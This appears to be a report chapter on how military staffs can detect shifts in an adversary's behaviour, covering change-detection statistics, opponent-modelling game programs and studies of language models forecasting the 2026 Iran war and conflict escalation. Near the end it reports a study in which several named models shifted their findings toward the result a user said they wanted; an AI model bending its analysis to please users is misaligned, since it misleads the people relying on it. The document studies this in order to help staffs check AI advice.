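Standard conformal martingales need the data to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same observations would be equally likely. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that data collected over time often break this assumption because each observation resembles the one before. WATCH relaxes the assumption, but a new observation may still depend only on which events came before, not on their order. The proof needs this condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after leaving it out of earlier versions of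 the paper. Retaliation does depend on order, since an opponent who fires a warning shot because of yesterday's boarding would not have fired it if the boarding had come a month ago.

The Bayesian filter accounts for some dependence between outcomes because it assumes that regimes last. But within a regime it counts each outcome as independent evidence, so four reports of the same alert make its estimates far too confident.

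The best remedy is usually to count incidents instead of patrols and treat each alert as one observation. This leaves fewer observations, but the four patrols were not four independent pieces of evidence. The staff can also give the advisor the previous response as an input, so that its errors reflect only what the past did not predict. The staff can then check old records for runs of misses. If a miss follows another miss much more often than it follows a hit, the staff should set the threshold by simulating similar runs instead of using the formula.

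### When outcomes arrive late

If every answer takes three weeks to arrive, the alarm comes three weeks later than the formulas give. The false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the staff processes the forecasts in the order it made them and the gambler places each bet before learning the answer. While the staff waits, a Bayesian filter can keep predicting, with a growing probability that the opponent has shifted, and the staff can rerun it when the answers come in.

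Answers that arrive at different speeds do more damage. Suppose units report an unexpected clash within the hour but report uneventful patrols only at the end of the month. For most of the month, the record contains too many misses, and the monitor may give a false alarm. If analysts take weeks to confirm a reported warning shot but accept "nothing happened" the same day, the record contains too many hits and the monitor responds late. The staff can prevent both errors by setting one waiting time for every forecast, long enough for the slowest answers, and leaving quick answers out of the sum until that time is up.

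## Opponents who change their behaviour on purpose

Statistical tests work best when a shift has nothing to do with the staff's own actions. A deceptive opponent can behave as the adversary model predicts for months, then change once the staff depends on the model. DiGiovanni (2021) describes this danger in games where one player tries to "teach" another mistaken beliefs about what it will do next.

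Games are a convenient place to study such opponents because researchers know exactly when the opponent changed and how much the player lost as a result, and can repeat the experiment thousands of times. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks game-playing programs by how they handle a changing opponent. The crudest ignore the change. Others gradually forget old data, prepare for particular types of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent believes. In most of the experiments, though, the researchers scripted the opponent to change at a set time, so it didn't time the change to exploit a weakness in the player.

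### Designs from before 2025

An early program, MDP-CL, explored to build a model of how its opponent behaved, then worked out the best reply and played it. As it played, it built a second model from recent rounds, compared it with the first every *w* rounds, and started again if the two differed by more than a threshold. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* that the best value of *w* is known only after the game. If *w* is too small, the second model rests on too little data and may differ from the first by chance, but if it is too large, the program keeps playing the wrong reply after the opponent has changed.

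The same group then developed DriftER, described in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017). The program predicts the opponent's next move, records whether the prediction was right, and puts a 95% confidence interval around its error rate so far. While the model fits, the upper end of that interval tends to fall as data accumulates. If the upper end rises *n* times in a row, the program discards the model and learns a new one.

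Suppose an advisor has been wrong about 10 of 100 patrols. The upper end of the interval is then 17.4%. Three more misses raise it to 18.5%, 19.4% and 20.4%, whereas a correct forecast at any point would have lowered it. So *n* rises in a row simply means *n* misses in a row. If a model that fits is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of *n* straight misses is at most ε*ⁿ*. Setting that equal to a small number δ gives

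*n* = ln δ / ln ε.

With ε at 10% and δ at 0.1%, *n* is 3. The paper presents this as a guarantee of detecting shifts with high probability, but the calculation only limits how often ordinary mistakes will look like a shift. A real shift may still take a while to produce three misses in a row. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, three consecutive misses take 24 patrols to appear on average, with about 1,110 patrols between false alarms. The cumulative sum needed 14 patrols, with about 860 between false alarms.

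After an alarm, DriftER has to learn a model of the opponent from scratch, and it assumes that the opponent won't change strategy in the meantime. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) introduced BPR+, which saves time by keeping a library of known strategies and the best reply to each. After every round, BPR+ calculates how probable its reward would have been against each strategy, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks a reply. It keeps every strategy's probability above zero, because later evidence could never raise a probability of zero. If recent rewards are improbable under every known strategy, it learns a new one and adds it to the library.

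The tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Some opponents began with tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, and switched to Bully, which always defects. BPR+ detected the switch within 3 rounds, while a version of MDP-CL that was also given the possible strategies took more than 30 to reach the best score. When Bully was missing from its library of strategies, BPR+ took about 60 rounds to detect and learn it, but only about 3 to recognize it when it came back.

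The opposite change, from Bully to tit for tat, was much harder to detect. The best reply to Bully is to defect every time, and tit for tat responds to constant defection by always defecting too. A player who keeps defecting therefore sees no difference, although it could now earn 3 points a round instead of 1. Researchers call this "shadowing". Without deliberate probing, BPR+ missed the change and averaged 0.99 points a round. With occasional experimental moves, it averaged 1.67. A player who knew about the change would have averaged 2. Against other changing opponents, the same probing lowered its average by at most 0.05 points a round.

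Shadowing can happen to a navy too. If it always escorts its supply ships, it will never learn that the opponent has stopped harassing unescorted ones. Sending a ship alone to find out could have far worse consequences than losing a point in a game. A safer way is to look for times when the routine broke by accident, such as a voyage on which the escort turned back with engine trouble.

BPR+ also assumes that the opponent isn't modelling it in return. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, dropped that assumption. Their program, Bayes-ToMoP, keeps one set of beliefs about the opponent's strategy and another about what the opponent expects the program to do. From the latter it predicts the opponent's best reply, then blends the prediction with its ordinary beliefs:

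blended belief(*j*) = (1 − *c*) × belief(*j*) + *c* if *j* is the predicted strategy, and (1 − *c*) × belief(*j*) if not.

The number *c* is the program's confidence in this kind of reasoning. If the program's record suggests a 70% chance that the opponent will attack on the left, but the program uses this reasoning to predict an attack on the right, a *c* of 0.5 raises the chance of an attack on the right from 30% to 65%. The program raises *c* while its win rate holds up and lowers it when the win rate drops.

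In a simple soccer game against an opponent using BPR-style reasoning, the older BPR method won 49.8% of the time and Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8%. Against opponents who switched at random between fixed strategies, Bayes-ToMoP's extra reasoning slightly lowered its win rate, to 98.2% compared with 99.4% for BPR. Its large advantage over the BPR-style opponent came from reasoning exactly one step further. It had no such advantage over a copy of itself, and a staff rarely knows how many steps ahead the other side is thinking.

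These programs learn from the score at the end of a round. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, wanted to detect a shift during play, from the opponent's actions alone. Their program, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for every strategy in its library. If a strategy gave probability *p* to the action the opponent took, the program adds 1 − *p* to that strategy's error and subtracts an allowance for normal randomness:

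allowance = α × Σ *pₐ*(1 − *pₐ*) + (1 − α) × (*k* − 1)/*k*

The sum runs over all *k* possible actions and gives the average error if the opponent is following the strategy. The fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* is the average error if the opponent picks actions at random. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strict the test is. Like a cumulative sum, the running error can't go below zero. When the running error for the strategy the program currently assumes reaches a threshold, the program switches to the strategy with the lowest error.

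For example, suppose a strategy predicts a protest with 85% probability and three other responses with 5% each. With α at 0.9, the allowance is 0.318, so a protest lowers the running error by 0.168 and any other response raises it by 0.632. If α is raised to 0.99, surprises raise the error slightly more and normal behaviour lowers it less, so the program reacts faster but gives more false alarms.

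OPS-DeMo earned an average reward of 90.0, compared with 60.1 for a program trained by standard reinforcement learning with no model of the other player. However, the "opponent" was its partner in a hunting game and switched between two targets every 100 steps. The library contained both of the partner's strategies, and the partner had no reason to hide which one it was using.

### When the opponent's depth of reasoning is unknown

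Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, studied how to act while the opponent's type is still uncertain. They used level-*k* reasoning, in which a level-0 player follows a simple routine, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and so on. They trained a library of replies for pursuers chasing an evader of unknown level. One program estimated the evader's level and used the matching reply. Another learned to choose replies based only on the reward they brought. It did better, although it often chose a reply that didn't match the evader's true level.

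An advisor that reports only the most likely account of an opponent leaves out information that the commander needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the evader is simple and a 40% chance it is cunning. Reply A earns 10 points against a simple evader but loses 20 against a cunning one. Reply B earns 6 points against a simple evader and 2 against a cunning one. A is the best reply to the more likely evader, but it loses 2 points on average, while B earns 4.4. In these experiments the evader kept the same level throughout each chase, so they don't test how well the programs handle a shift.

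### Four kinds of shift in poker

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most detailed recent test of deliberate shifts. It used Leduc, a toy version of poker with only six cards, which is small enough for a computer to analyse completely. The opponents changed in four ways. Some switched abruptly from tight play (betting on few hands) to loose play (betting on many). Some went from aggressive to passive play. Some drifted gradually over 20 to 40 hands. Others used a bait-and-switch, showing a habit that could be exploited and then dropping it.

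The table shows four of the methods tested, including the new one, SafeAdapt. Count statistics tallies the opponent's past actions. OX-Search looks for profitable replies while limiting how exploitable they are. StratFormer is a neural network trained to model opponents.

The first number in each cell is regret, or how much less the player won after the shift than it could have. The second is the number of hands before the player was again steadily beating its cautious fallback. The last is the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random case with a shift than to a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

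| Shift | Count statistics | OX-Search | StratFormer | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight to loose | 0.128 / 29.4 / 0.64 | 0.071 / 16.8 / 0.77 | 0.084 / 19.5 / 0.73 | 0.044 / 8.6 / 0.88 |
| Aggressive to passive | 0.143 / 32.6 / 0.62 | 0.077 / 18.2 / 0.76 | 0.091 / 21.0 / 0.71 | 0.049 / 9.8 / 0.87 |
| Gradual drift | 0.092 / 24.1 / 0.61 | 0.057 / 15.3 / 0.74 | 0.065 / 16.9 / 0.72 | 0.033 / 8.1 / 0.86 |
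| Bait-and-switch | 0.178 / 41.7 / 0.68 | 0.096 / 22.5 / 0.80 | 0.119 / 27.4 / 0.75 | 0.058 / 11.9 / 0.90 |

Bait-and-switch was the easiest shift for all four methods to detect, but it also caused the largest losses, probably because the bait had led the player to rely on the habit that then disappeared. Gradual drift caused the smallest losses for every method, even though it was the hardest shift for three of the four to detect. A staff therefore can't use detection accuracy alone to judge how well protected it is.

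A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can also miss many shifts and raise mostly false alarms. If its scores for cases with and without a shift follow normal curves of equal width, and the player accepts false alarms in 5% of cases without a shift, it will catch about 57% of shifts. If only one case in a hundred has a shift, about nine in ten alarms will be false.

### A fallback that limits the damage

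A player can limit its losses by never moving far from a policy that no opponent can exploit badly. Suppose that each night a convoy takes either a northern or a southern road, and an ambusher watches one of them. The convoy's fallback is to pick a road at random with equal chances, because it then meets an ambush half the time whatever the ambusher does.

Now suppose the ambusher has watched the northern road on 70% of nights. Always going south would cut the convoy's risk to 30%, but the risk would rise to 100% if the ambusher noticed and moved south. If the convoy goes south on only 60% of nights, its risk is 46% while the ambusher's habit lasts and at most 60% if it changes. This mix improves on the fallback's 50% risk by only 4 percentage points, but it can be at most 10 points worse.

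SafeAdapt applies this idea to a whole session of poker. Its fallback is a fixed policy close to a game-theoretic equilibrium. At each decision, the program can mix in some play that exploits the opponent. It measures how far the mixture departs from the fallback using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determines how quickly a cumulative sum detects a change, and subtracts that divergence from a budget for the session. The program returns to the fallback when the budget runs out or the evidence of a shift in the opponent's play passes a threshold. A shift doesn't refill the budget.

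The budget limits the possible loss. If the departures in a session add up to at most *B*, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any set of outcomes can change by at most √(*B*/2). If winnings always lie between −*U* and *U*, average winnings can therefore differ from the fallback's by at most

2*U* × √(*B*/2) = *U*√(2*B*).

The convoy's 60–40 mix uses about 0.02 of the budget on one night. If a safe arrival counts as 1 and an ambush as −1, the formula allows the average score to fall by 0.2, which is the drop that occurs if the ambusher moves south. The limit is looser over many decisions. Ten nights of the same mix can lower the convoy's average total score by at most 2 points, but the formula allows a drop of 6.3. The limit is also only relative to the fallback, so the convoy can stay within it and still do badly if the fallback itself is bad.

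Caution leads to worse results when the opponent hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues varied the budget and measured both the average gain against weak opponents and the loss against the worst-case opponent, relative to the fallback.

| Budget | Gain against weak opponents | Loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Small | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Medium | 0.063 | 0.012 |
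| Large | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| Unlimited | 0.104 | 0.092 |

Compared with unlimited adaptation, the medium budget reduces the gain by 39% and the worst loss by 87%. The very small budget reduces the gain by 75% but lowers the worst loss only slightly further. Hu and colleagues also retrained the program with parts missing. With both the budget and the shift detector, the worst loss was 0.013 and recovery took 8.9 hands. Without the detector, the worst loss was 0.036 and recovery took 24.9 hands. Without the cumulative budget, the worst loss was 0.051 and recovery took 18.7 hands. The budget's limit on commitment therefore did more to contain the worst loss, while the detector did more to speed up recovery.

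A staff that goes back to a fallback can still keep some of what it has learned. *CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates how a computer network works from the attacker's strategy. How a network responds to a given attack depends on its software and defences, which stay the same when the attacker changes tactics. In principle, a defender can keep that part of the model and relearn only the attacker's choices. Similarly, a staff watching a river border could keep its estimate of how fast the opponent can build a bridge, even after it stops trusting its estimate of whether the opponent wants to build one.

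### How far the poker results carry over to states

These numbers don't carry over to real operations. Recovering from a bait-and-switch in 12 hands is quick in poker, but 12 weekly patrols take almost three months. The programs also had far more practice than any staff could get. In a larger poker game in the same study, training the fallback policy took two million steps, and each learned method had 500,000 practice interactions.

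Poker also has fixed rules, known moves and countable winnings, and what one side wins the other loses. A state can do something nobody had listed, its opponents can only guess what it values, and a war can leave both sides worse off. So although a computer can find a policy for Leduc that no opponent could exploit badly, nobody can compute one for a state. A staff has to choose its fallback by judgement and may be wrong about how safe it is. Even within poker, detection was worse on records of human play than in the toy game. On those records, SafeAdapt had an AUROC of 0.81 and adapted falsely in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.64 and 15.5% for simple counting.

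Some of the reasoning should still hold because it doesn't depend on the number of hands. A state's own routine can hide a change in its opponent, just as constant defection hid the change from Bully to tit for tat. A state that has staked a lot on a forecast will also lose a lot if the forecast fails, even if it notices quickly. The methods are most useful where encounters are frequent and similar, as with network intrusions, air intercepts or the missile salvoes that Iran kept adjusting in 2025.

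### When the opponent gives nothing away

The bait-and-switch opponent in poker keeps playing after the switch, so the player can learn from the hands it loses. An opponent planning one decisive attack may behave normally until the attack begins. If it does, every observation before the attack is equally likely whether or not the opponent has shifted, so each step of the cumulative sum is zero. No threshold or amount of extra data from that period can reveal the shift. Probing won't help either if the opponent answers probes as it always has.

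Detection then has to rely on preparations that the opponent can't hide without weakening the attack. The game experiments don't test this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. In the river example, seeing bridging equipment at night had a likelihood ratio of 20. The opponent could move the equipment in small groups under cloud cover, so that the staff saw it on 10% of nights before an attack instead of 40%. That would reduce the ratio to 5, but the move would take longer and the attack might have to start with fewer bridges.

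Alternatively, the opponent could make the movements routine. If the staff saw bridging equipment on 20% of ordinary nights instead of 2%, seeing it would only double the odds of an attack. But the opponent would have to pay for about ten times as many movements, and a statistical monitor could catch the increase until the staff accepted it as normal. A staff should therefore record when a harmless routine began and ask what the opponent gains by paying for it.

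Large attacks usually need some preparation that is hard to hide. Even Hamas had to rehearse its assault where Israeli sentries could watch. But cutting a seabed cable may need only one ship that already has a reason to be in the area. An act like that may involve no preparation that is hard to hide, so the staff can't count on a warning and has to limit how much it relies on the model being right.

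## Checking a language model's judgement in a new crisis

A statistical monitor needs weeks of forecasts and outcomes, and a poker program needs thousands of hands. A staff has neither in the first days of a crisis, when the quickest source of advice is a language model. The model will answer any question about the opponent, including whether the opponent has changed, but that answer may be unreliable if the crisis is unlike anything in its training text.

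*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that AI will not end intelligence surprises. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, takes his best example from Cuba in 1962. For 38 days, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island because officials disagreed about the political risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

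The analysts had thought of the missiles and dismissed them. A language model can also name almost any action an opponent might take, so it is more likely to give an action too little weight because the record contains no example of it than to leave it out. Brenner doubts that more data would help, because opponents hide what matters most and synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to fill gaps, imitates the same history. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but says nobody should rely on it for judgement.

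However, people made the mistake in 1962, and they too have only the past to learn from. A forecaster should be judged on whether they let new evidence override the record. A language model can use new reports as well as its training text, so researchers can test this by giving it news of a crisis that began after its training ended. The Cuban crisis wouldn't work as a test, because the model's training text includes how it ended.

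### The first week of the 2026 Iran war

Li and colleagues tested five language models on the crisis that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers could be checked against events. For each moment, they gave the models the news published up to then and asked each question separately. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last.

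On 27 February, while talks continued in Geneva, all five models estimated a 75% to 90% chance of direct American strikes on Iran. Some answers included the argument that the United States had sent too large a force to withdraw it without major concessions. These were good forecasts, and they are evidence against the idea that a language model can only predict that a situation will continue unchanged.

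But the models sounded much less sure of war when the question was about diplomacy. The study's scores imply these probabilities:

| Model | US strikes Iran | US puts sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 126% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 126% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 140% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 135% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 140% |

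A government can favour diplomacy and still strike in the end, so the questions are not exact opposites. Even so, a commander who asked Gemini only about diplomacy would have expected more talks. When asked how the dispute would be resolved, all five models described a fairly quick negotiated settlement and presented the military build-up mainly as pressure.

As the war went on, the models predicted that it would last longer. In the first phase, Claude predicted two to eight weeks of intense combat before the outline of a ceasefire. By 6 March it was predicting six to twelve weeks. Gemini first predicted two to four decisive weeks, then four to eight weeks of heavy fighting, with hostilities ending after three to six months. There was an uneasy truce by May, so the first estimates were not absurd. But a staff that planned its ammunition on the estimates of 28 February would have had to revise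 the plan within a week.

The answers about Iran's retaliation come closest to showing that a model can detect a shift in an adversary's behaviour. Iran had responded weakly to American strikes in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, Claude warned against predicting Iran's next response from that one, on the grounds that a country that had survived one attack no longer feared total war, and Gemini made a similar point. But in another answer, Claude attributed the idea to an analyst's article in its news file. It may only have repeated what commentators had already noticed, which it could not do for a shift nobody had written about.

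That other answer also reveals a flaw in the test. Asked whether Iran would retaliate, Claude listed Iranian missile strikes on bases in five countries as events that had already happened. It also named Iran's new supreme leader, who was appointed on 3 March, according to the study. Later news had evidently got into the file. The answers quoted from 27 February show no knowledge of later events, so the forecast of American strikes is better evidence than anything the models wrote about retaliation.

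The models also made some of the same mistakes. After the damage to Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, their estimates of the chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments ranged from 66% to 95%. Iran had not withdrawn by the time the study closed in mid-March.

The models' average score was 0.72, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always says 50% gets 0.5. They did best on energy and trade (0.79) and worst on political signals and on the war's spread to other countries (0.67 for both). These scores are a poor measure of calibration because forecasters can raise their average score by overstating their confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70.

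### Older models against a simple formula

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical formula. Each had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level, in 660 cases covering 30 months in each of 22 countries. The language models received only the country's name and the dates. The regression received eleven features of the previous month, such as the number of deaths and whether the last two weeks had been worse than the two before, but not the country's name.

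Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event. The heavily covered group was Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. The seven least covered countries included Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Forecaster | Heavily covered: caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 115 | Least covered: caught, of 53 | False alarms, of 157 |
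|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 5 | 115 | 53 | 157 |
| Regression | 5 | 17 | 34 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, name only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 3 | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| Llama, name only | 2 | 33 | 53 | 157 |
| Llama with event counts | 3 | 32 | 21 | 49 |

GPT-4o predicted no escalation for each of the 120 heavily covered cases, so it was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama predicted escalation for each of the 210 least covered cases. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting.

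That conclusion is too strong for the first round of the test. Deaths escalated in about 4% of the heavily covered cases, so "no" was the best guess every time for a forecaster who knew only the name and the date. If Nemkova had asked for probabilities, a model that answered 4% in each case would have been well calibrated but given no warning of the escalations.

The second round was fairer because Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. GPT-4o then caught three of the five escalations in the heavily covered countries, but in the least covered ones it caught only 8, down from 32. The regression still did better, but it had richer and more recent data and had been trained on earlier years in the same countries. Both language models date from 2024, and Nemkova notes that newer models, or ones that reason at length, may behave differently.

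In the heavily covered countries, 17 of the regression's 22 alarms were false, so a staff that ran it every month on one such country could expect a false alarm about every seven months. Its alarm for October 2023 is weak evidence that it could predict the Hamas attack. It used no information about Hamas, and a formula that raises an alarm in 22 of 120 cases would flag any given month by chance about 18% of the time.

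A staff could instead ask the model whether the crisis is beyond its ability to judge. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested this in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, using Llama 3.3 on 310 cases from five countries, and this time the model had a full file of evidence. In some versions, it had to choose the kind of uncertainty it faced from a list that included "distribution shift". When every diagnosis led to the same instruction, the list made almost no difference, and the model caught 33 of 65 escalations with or without it. When each diagnosis led to its own instruction, the model caught 44. But it caught 38 when the researchers assigned the diagnoses at random, and the difference between 44 and 38 may be due to chance.

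Even the best version hardly beat a forecaster that always predicts escalation. The paper's main score, F1, combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were right. The best version scored 0.379. Predicting escalation in all 310 cases would have scored 0.347, more than any of the other five versions. After the researchers rescaled the model's confidence, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166. A forecaster who gave a 21% chance every time would have scored the same (0.21 × 0.79), because escalations came in 21% of cases.

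The model also rarely diagnosed a shift, and about 93% of its diagnoses were "model ambiguity" or "conflicting sources". In twelve countries that the researchers had not used before, the version with separate instructions did no better overall than ordinary reflection. An old model's assessment that its knowledge still applies is therefore very weak evidence that it does.

### How well current systems forecast

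AI forecasting has improved a lot since those models came out. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. That September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

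Metaculus also runs a contest between professional forecasters and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Metaculus, 1.25 in spring 2026.

Some forecasters dispute the claim that AI has caught up. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench measures new AI systems against predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. The institute concedes that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

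*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises an objection that matters more to a military staff. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. By August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. In a new crisis, there may be no market on a question such as whether the opponent will cross a river, so the advisor would have no price to start from.

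A good average score can also hide failures in the cases where an opponent changes. Suppose the opponent breaks with its past in 5 questions out of 100. One advisor gives only a 10% chance to the events that then happen, for a Brier score of 0.81 on those questions. Another gives them 50%, for a score of 0.25. If the first scores 0.07 on the 95 ordinary questions and the second scores 0.10, both average about 0.107 overall, even though a staff would much rather have the second.

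Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions and asks how far that skill extends. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an opponent would respond to more patrols. Experts told Alexander that AI still trails the best superforecasters on these. Alexander also reports that top human and AI forecasters both keep misjudging the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. A single miss proves little, but Alexander says that these forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

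### Too little movement, or too much

An advisor that starts with the wrong expectation can still recover if it responds sensibly to new evidence. Li and colleagues report that EvolveCast, a 2025 study, found that language models usually revise their forecasts inconsistently and too cautiously. In the opening days of a war, such an advisor would stay close to the old pattern even as contrary reports accumulated.

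By contrast, Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving models recent news did not improve their scores on geopolitics questions. They asked four models 150 questions about events in the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten extracts from the news. On the 25 questions about geopolitics, the news lowered GPT-4.1's score from 22 correct answers to 19. Two other models lost one each, and GPT-5 stayed at 21. On finance questions, the news raised GPT-4.1's score from 10 to 17. With so few questions, a change of one or two correct answers means little.

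News headlines led models into some of the errors. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that called such tariffs likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence, and was wrong. Another question was about an academic programme, but a model answered it as if it were about a trucking show with the same initials, which had been in the news it read. A staff could run into the same problem with code names, or with two armies that use the same brigade numbers.

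A staff cannot correct the advisor by always pushing its forecasts further in the direction of the news, because the same model may revise a forecast too little after a confirmed troop movement and too much after a confidently worded headline.

A model's answer can also shift when the user's wording favors a particular result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* measured this with simulated hospital prices before and after a merger. Some requests only asked how the merger affected prices, while others said that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they had not. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all found a much smaller effect when the user wanted none. Because the researchers had built the data, they knew that the wording was pulling these models away from the right answer. Wording may not shift forecasts of war by the same amount, but the totals of 126% to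 140% in the Iran study suggest that it does shift them.

### Checks a staff can run in the first days

Replacing the opponent's name with an invented one is a useful test only if the model can't identify the real country. The staff therefore has to disguise places, leaders and weapons too, then ask the model in a separate session which country the report describes. If it names the right country, the disguise has failed.

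A lower forecast for the named country may be justified, because names carry information. In Nemkova's data, deaths escalated in 4 of Iran's 30 months and in 132 of all 660 cases, which justifies dividing the odds by about 1.6 when a report names Iran. If an advisor gives a 15% chance of escalation for the disguised report and 2% once the name is restored, it has divided the odds by almost nine, far more than the record supports. This check is an inference, because Nemkova blames the country's name for the models' errors but never removed it from their prompts. The regression's success shows only that a forecaster does not need the name.

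A simple baseline is easier to set up and has actually been tested. One of Nemkova's baselines predicts escalation if deaths in the last 14 days were more than 1.3 times the deaths in the 14 days before. In the heavily covered countries, this rule caught three of the five escalations with 18 false alarms, which was better than either language model. If the baseline predicts escalation and the advisor does not, the advisor should have to point to specific evidence for its view. No experiment has tried using such disagreements to detect an adversary model that is out of regime, though, so this use is also an inference. A baseline built on deaths is also no use against an opponent who keeps the border quiet until the day of the attack.

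To reverse the framing, the staff asks in one session for the probability that the opponent will attack within 30 days, and in another for the probability that it will not. The staff uses the same definition of an attack in both questions and runs each several times. The two probabilities should add up to about 100%. The staff can then repeat the first question, adding in one version that the commander hopes for calm and in another that the commander expects war. If the forecast ranges from 3% to 20%, the commander should see the whole range. The hospital experiment shows that this method can expose an unstable answer, but it didn't involve crises or test whether unstable answers become more common after a shift. A forecast that stays at 1% under every wording can still be wrong, because the advisor may be relying on an outdated pattern.

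Adding evidence in stages shows which reports move the forecast. The staff starts with background only, then adds one report at a time, using a fresh session for each stage. It compares each change in the forecast with the likelihood ratio it assigned to that report in advance. Bridging equipment at the river, with its ratio of 20, should raise a 0.1% chance of attack to about 2%. An advisor that moves only to 0.15% is updating too little. If a newspaper column predicting war moves the forecast more than the bridging equipment does, the advisor is probably following the press. The staff can also give the same reports in a different order, which should leave the final forecast about the same unless the order matters. Li and colleagues used stages to watch forecasts change, and Karkar and Chopra compared answers with and without news. The check against likelihood ratios written in advance is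 an inference from their results.

Comparing several models is the check most likely to give false reassurance, because the models may share errors. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about one question in 3,000. But if half of each model's errors come from a shared source, such as news archives or expert consensus, all five will be wrong together on about one question in ten. The Iran study suggests that shared errors are a problem in practice. Its five models came from five developers, two of them Chinese, and all overestimated the chance that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments.

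Adding more models does not solve the problem. In the summer contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, a far wider gap than for the team of the ten best bots. Brenner warns that a consensus among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely. This is an argument, not a measured result, but it is a good reason not to count agreement among five models as five separate opinions.

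Disagreement between models is more useful, because it can lead the staff to the evidence behind each answer. In the Iran study, the models' estimates of the chance that Britain would directly join the war ranged from 15% to 65%. Gemini gave the highest estimate, in an answer that relied on opposition politicians' demands that Britain join. Claude gave 18%, citing the fact that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf. A staff that saw both answers could have checked where the ships were. Britain had not joined by the time the study ended.

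## Keeping analysts able to notice that the advisor is wrong

Checking an AI advisor usually ends with someone looking at an odd result and deciding whether it matters. The check is wasted if that person dismisses the result because they already trust the advisor. For example, a staff might ask how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen, get answers that add up to 140%, and still send the forecast to the commander because the advisor has been right all year.

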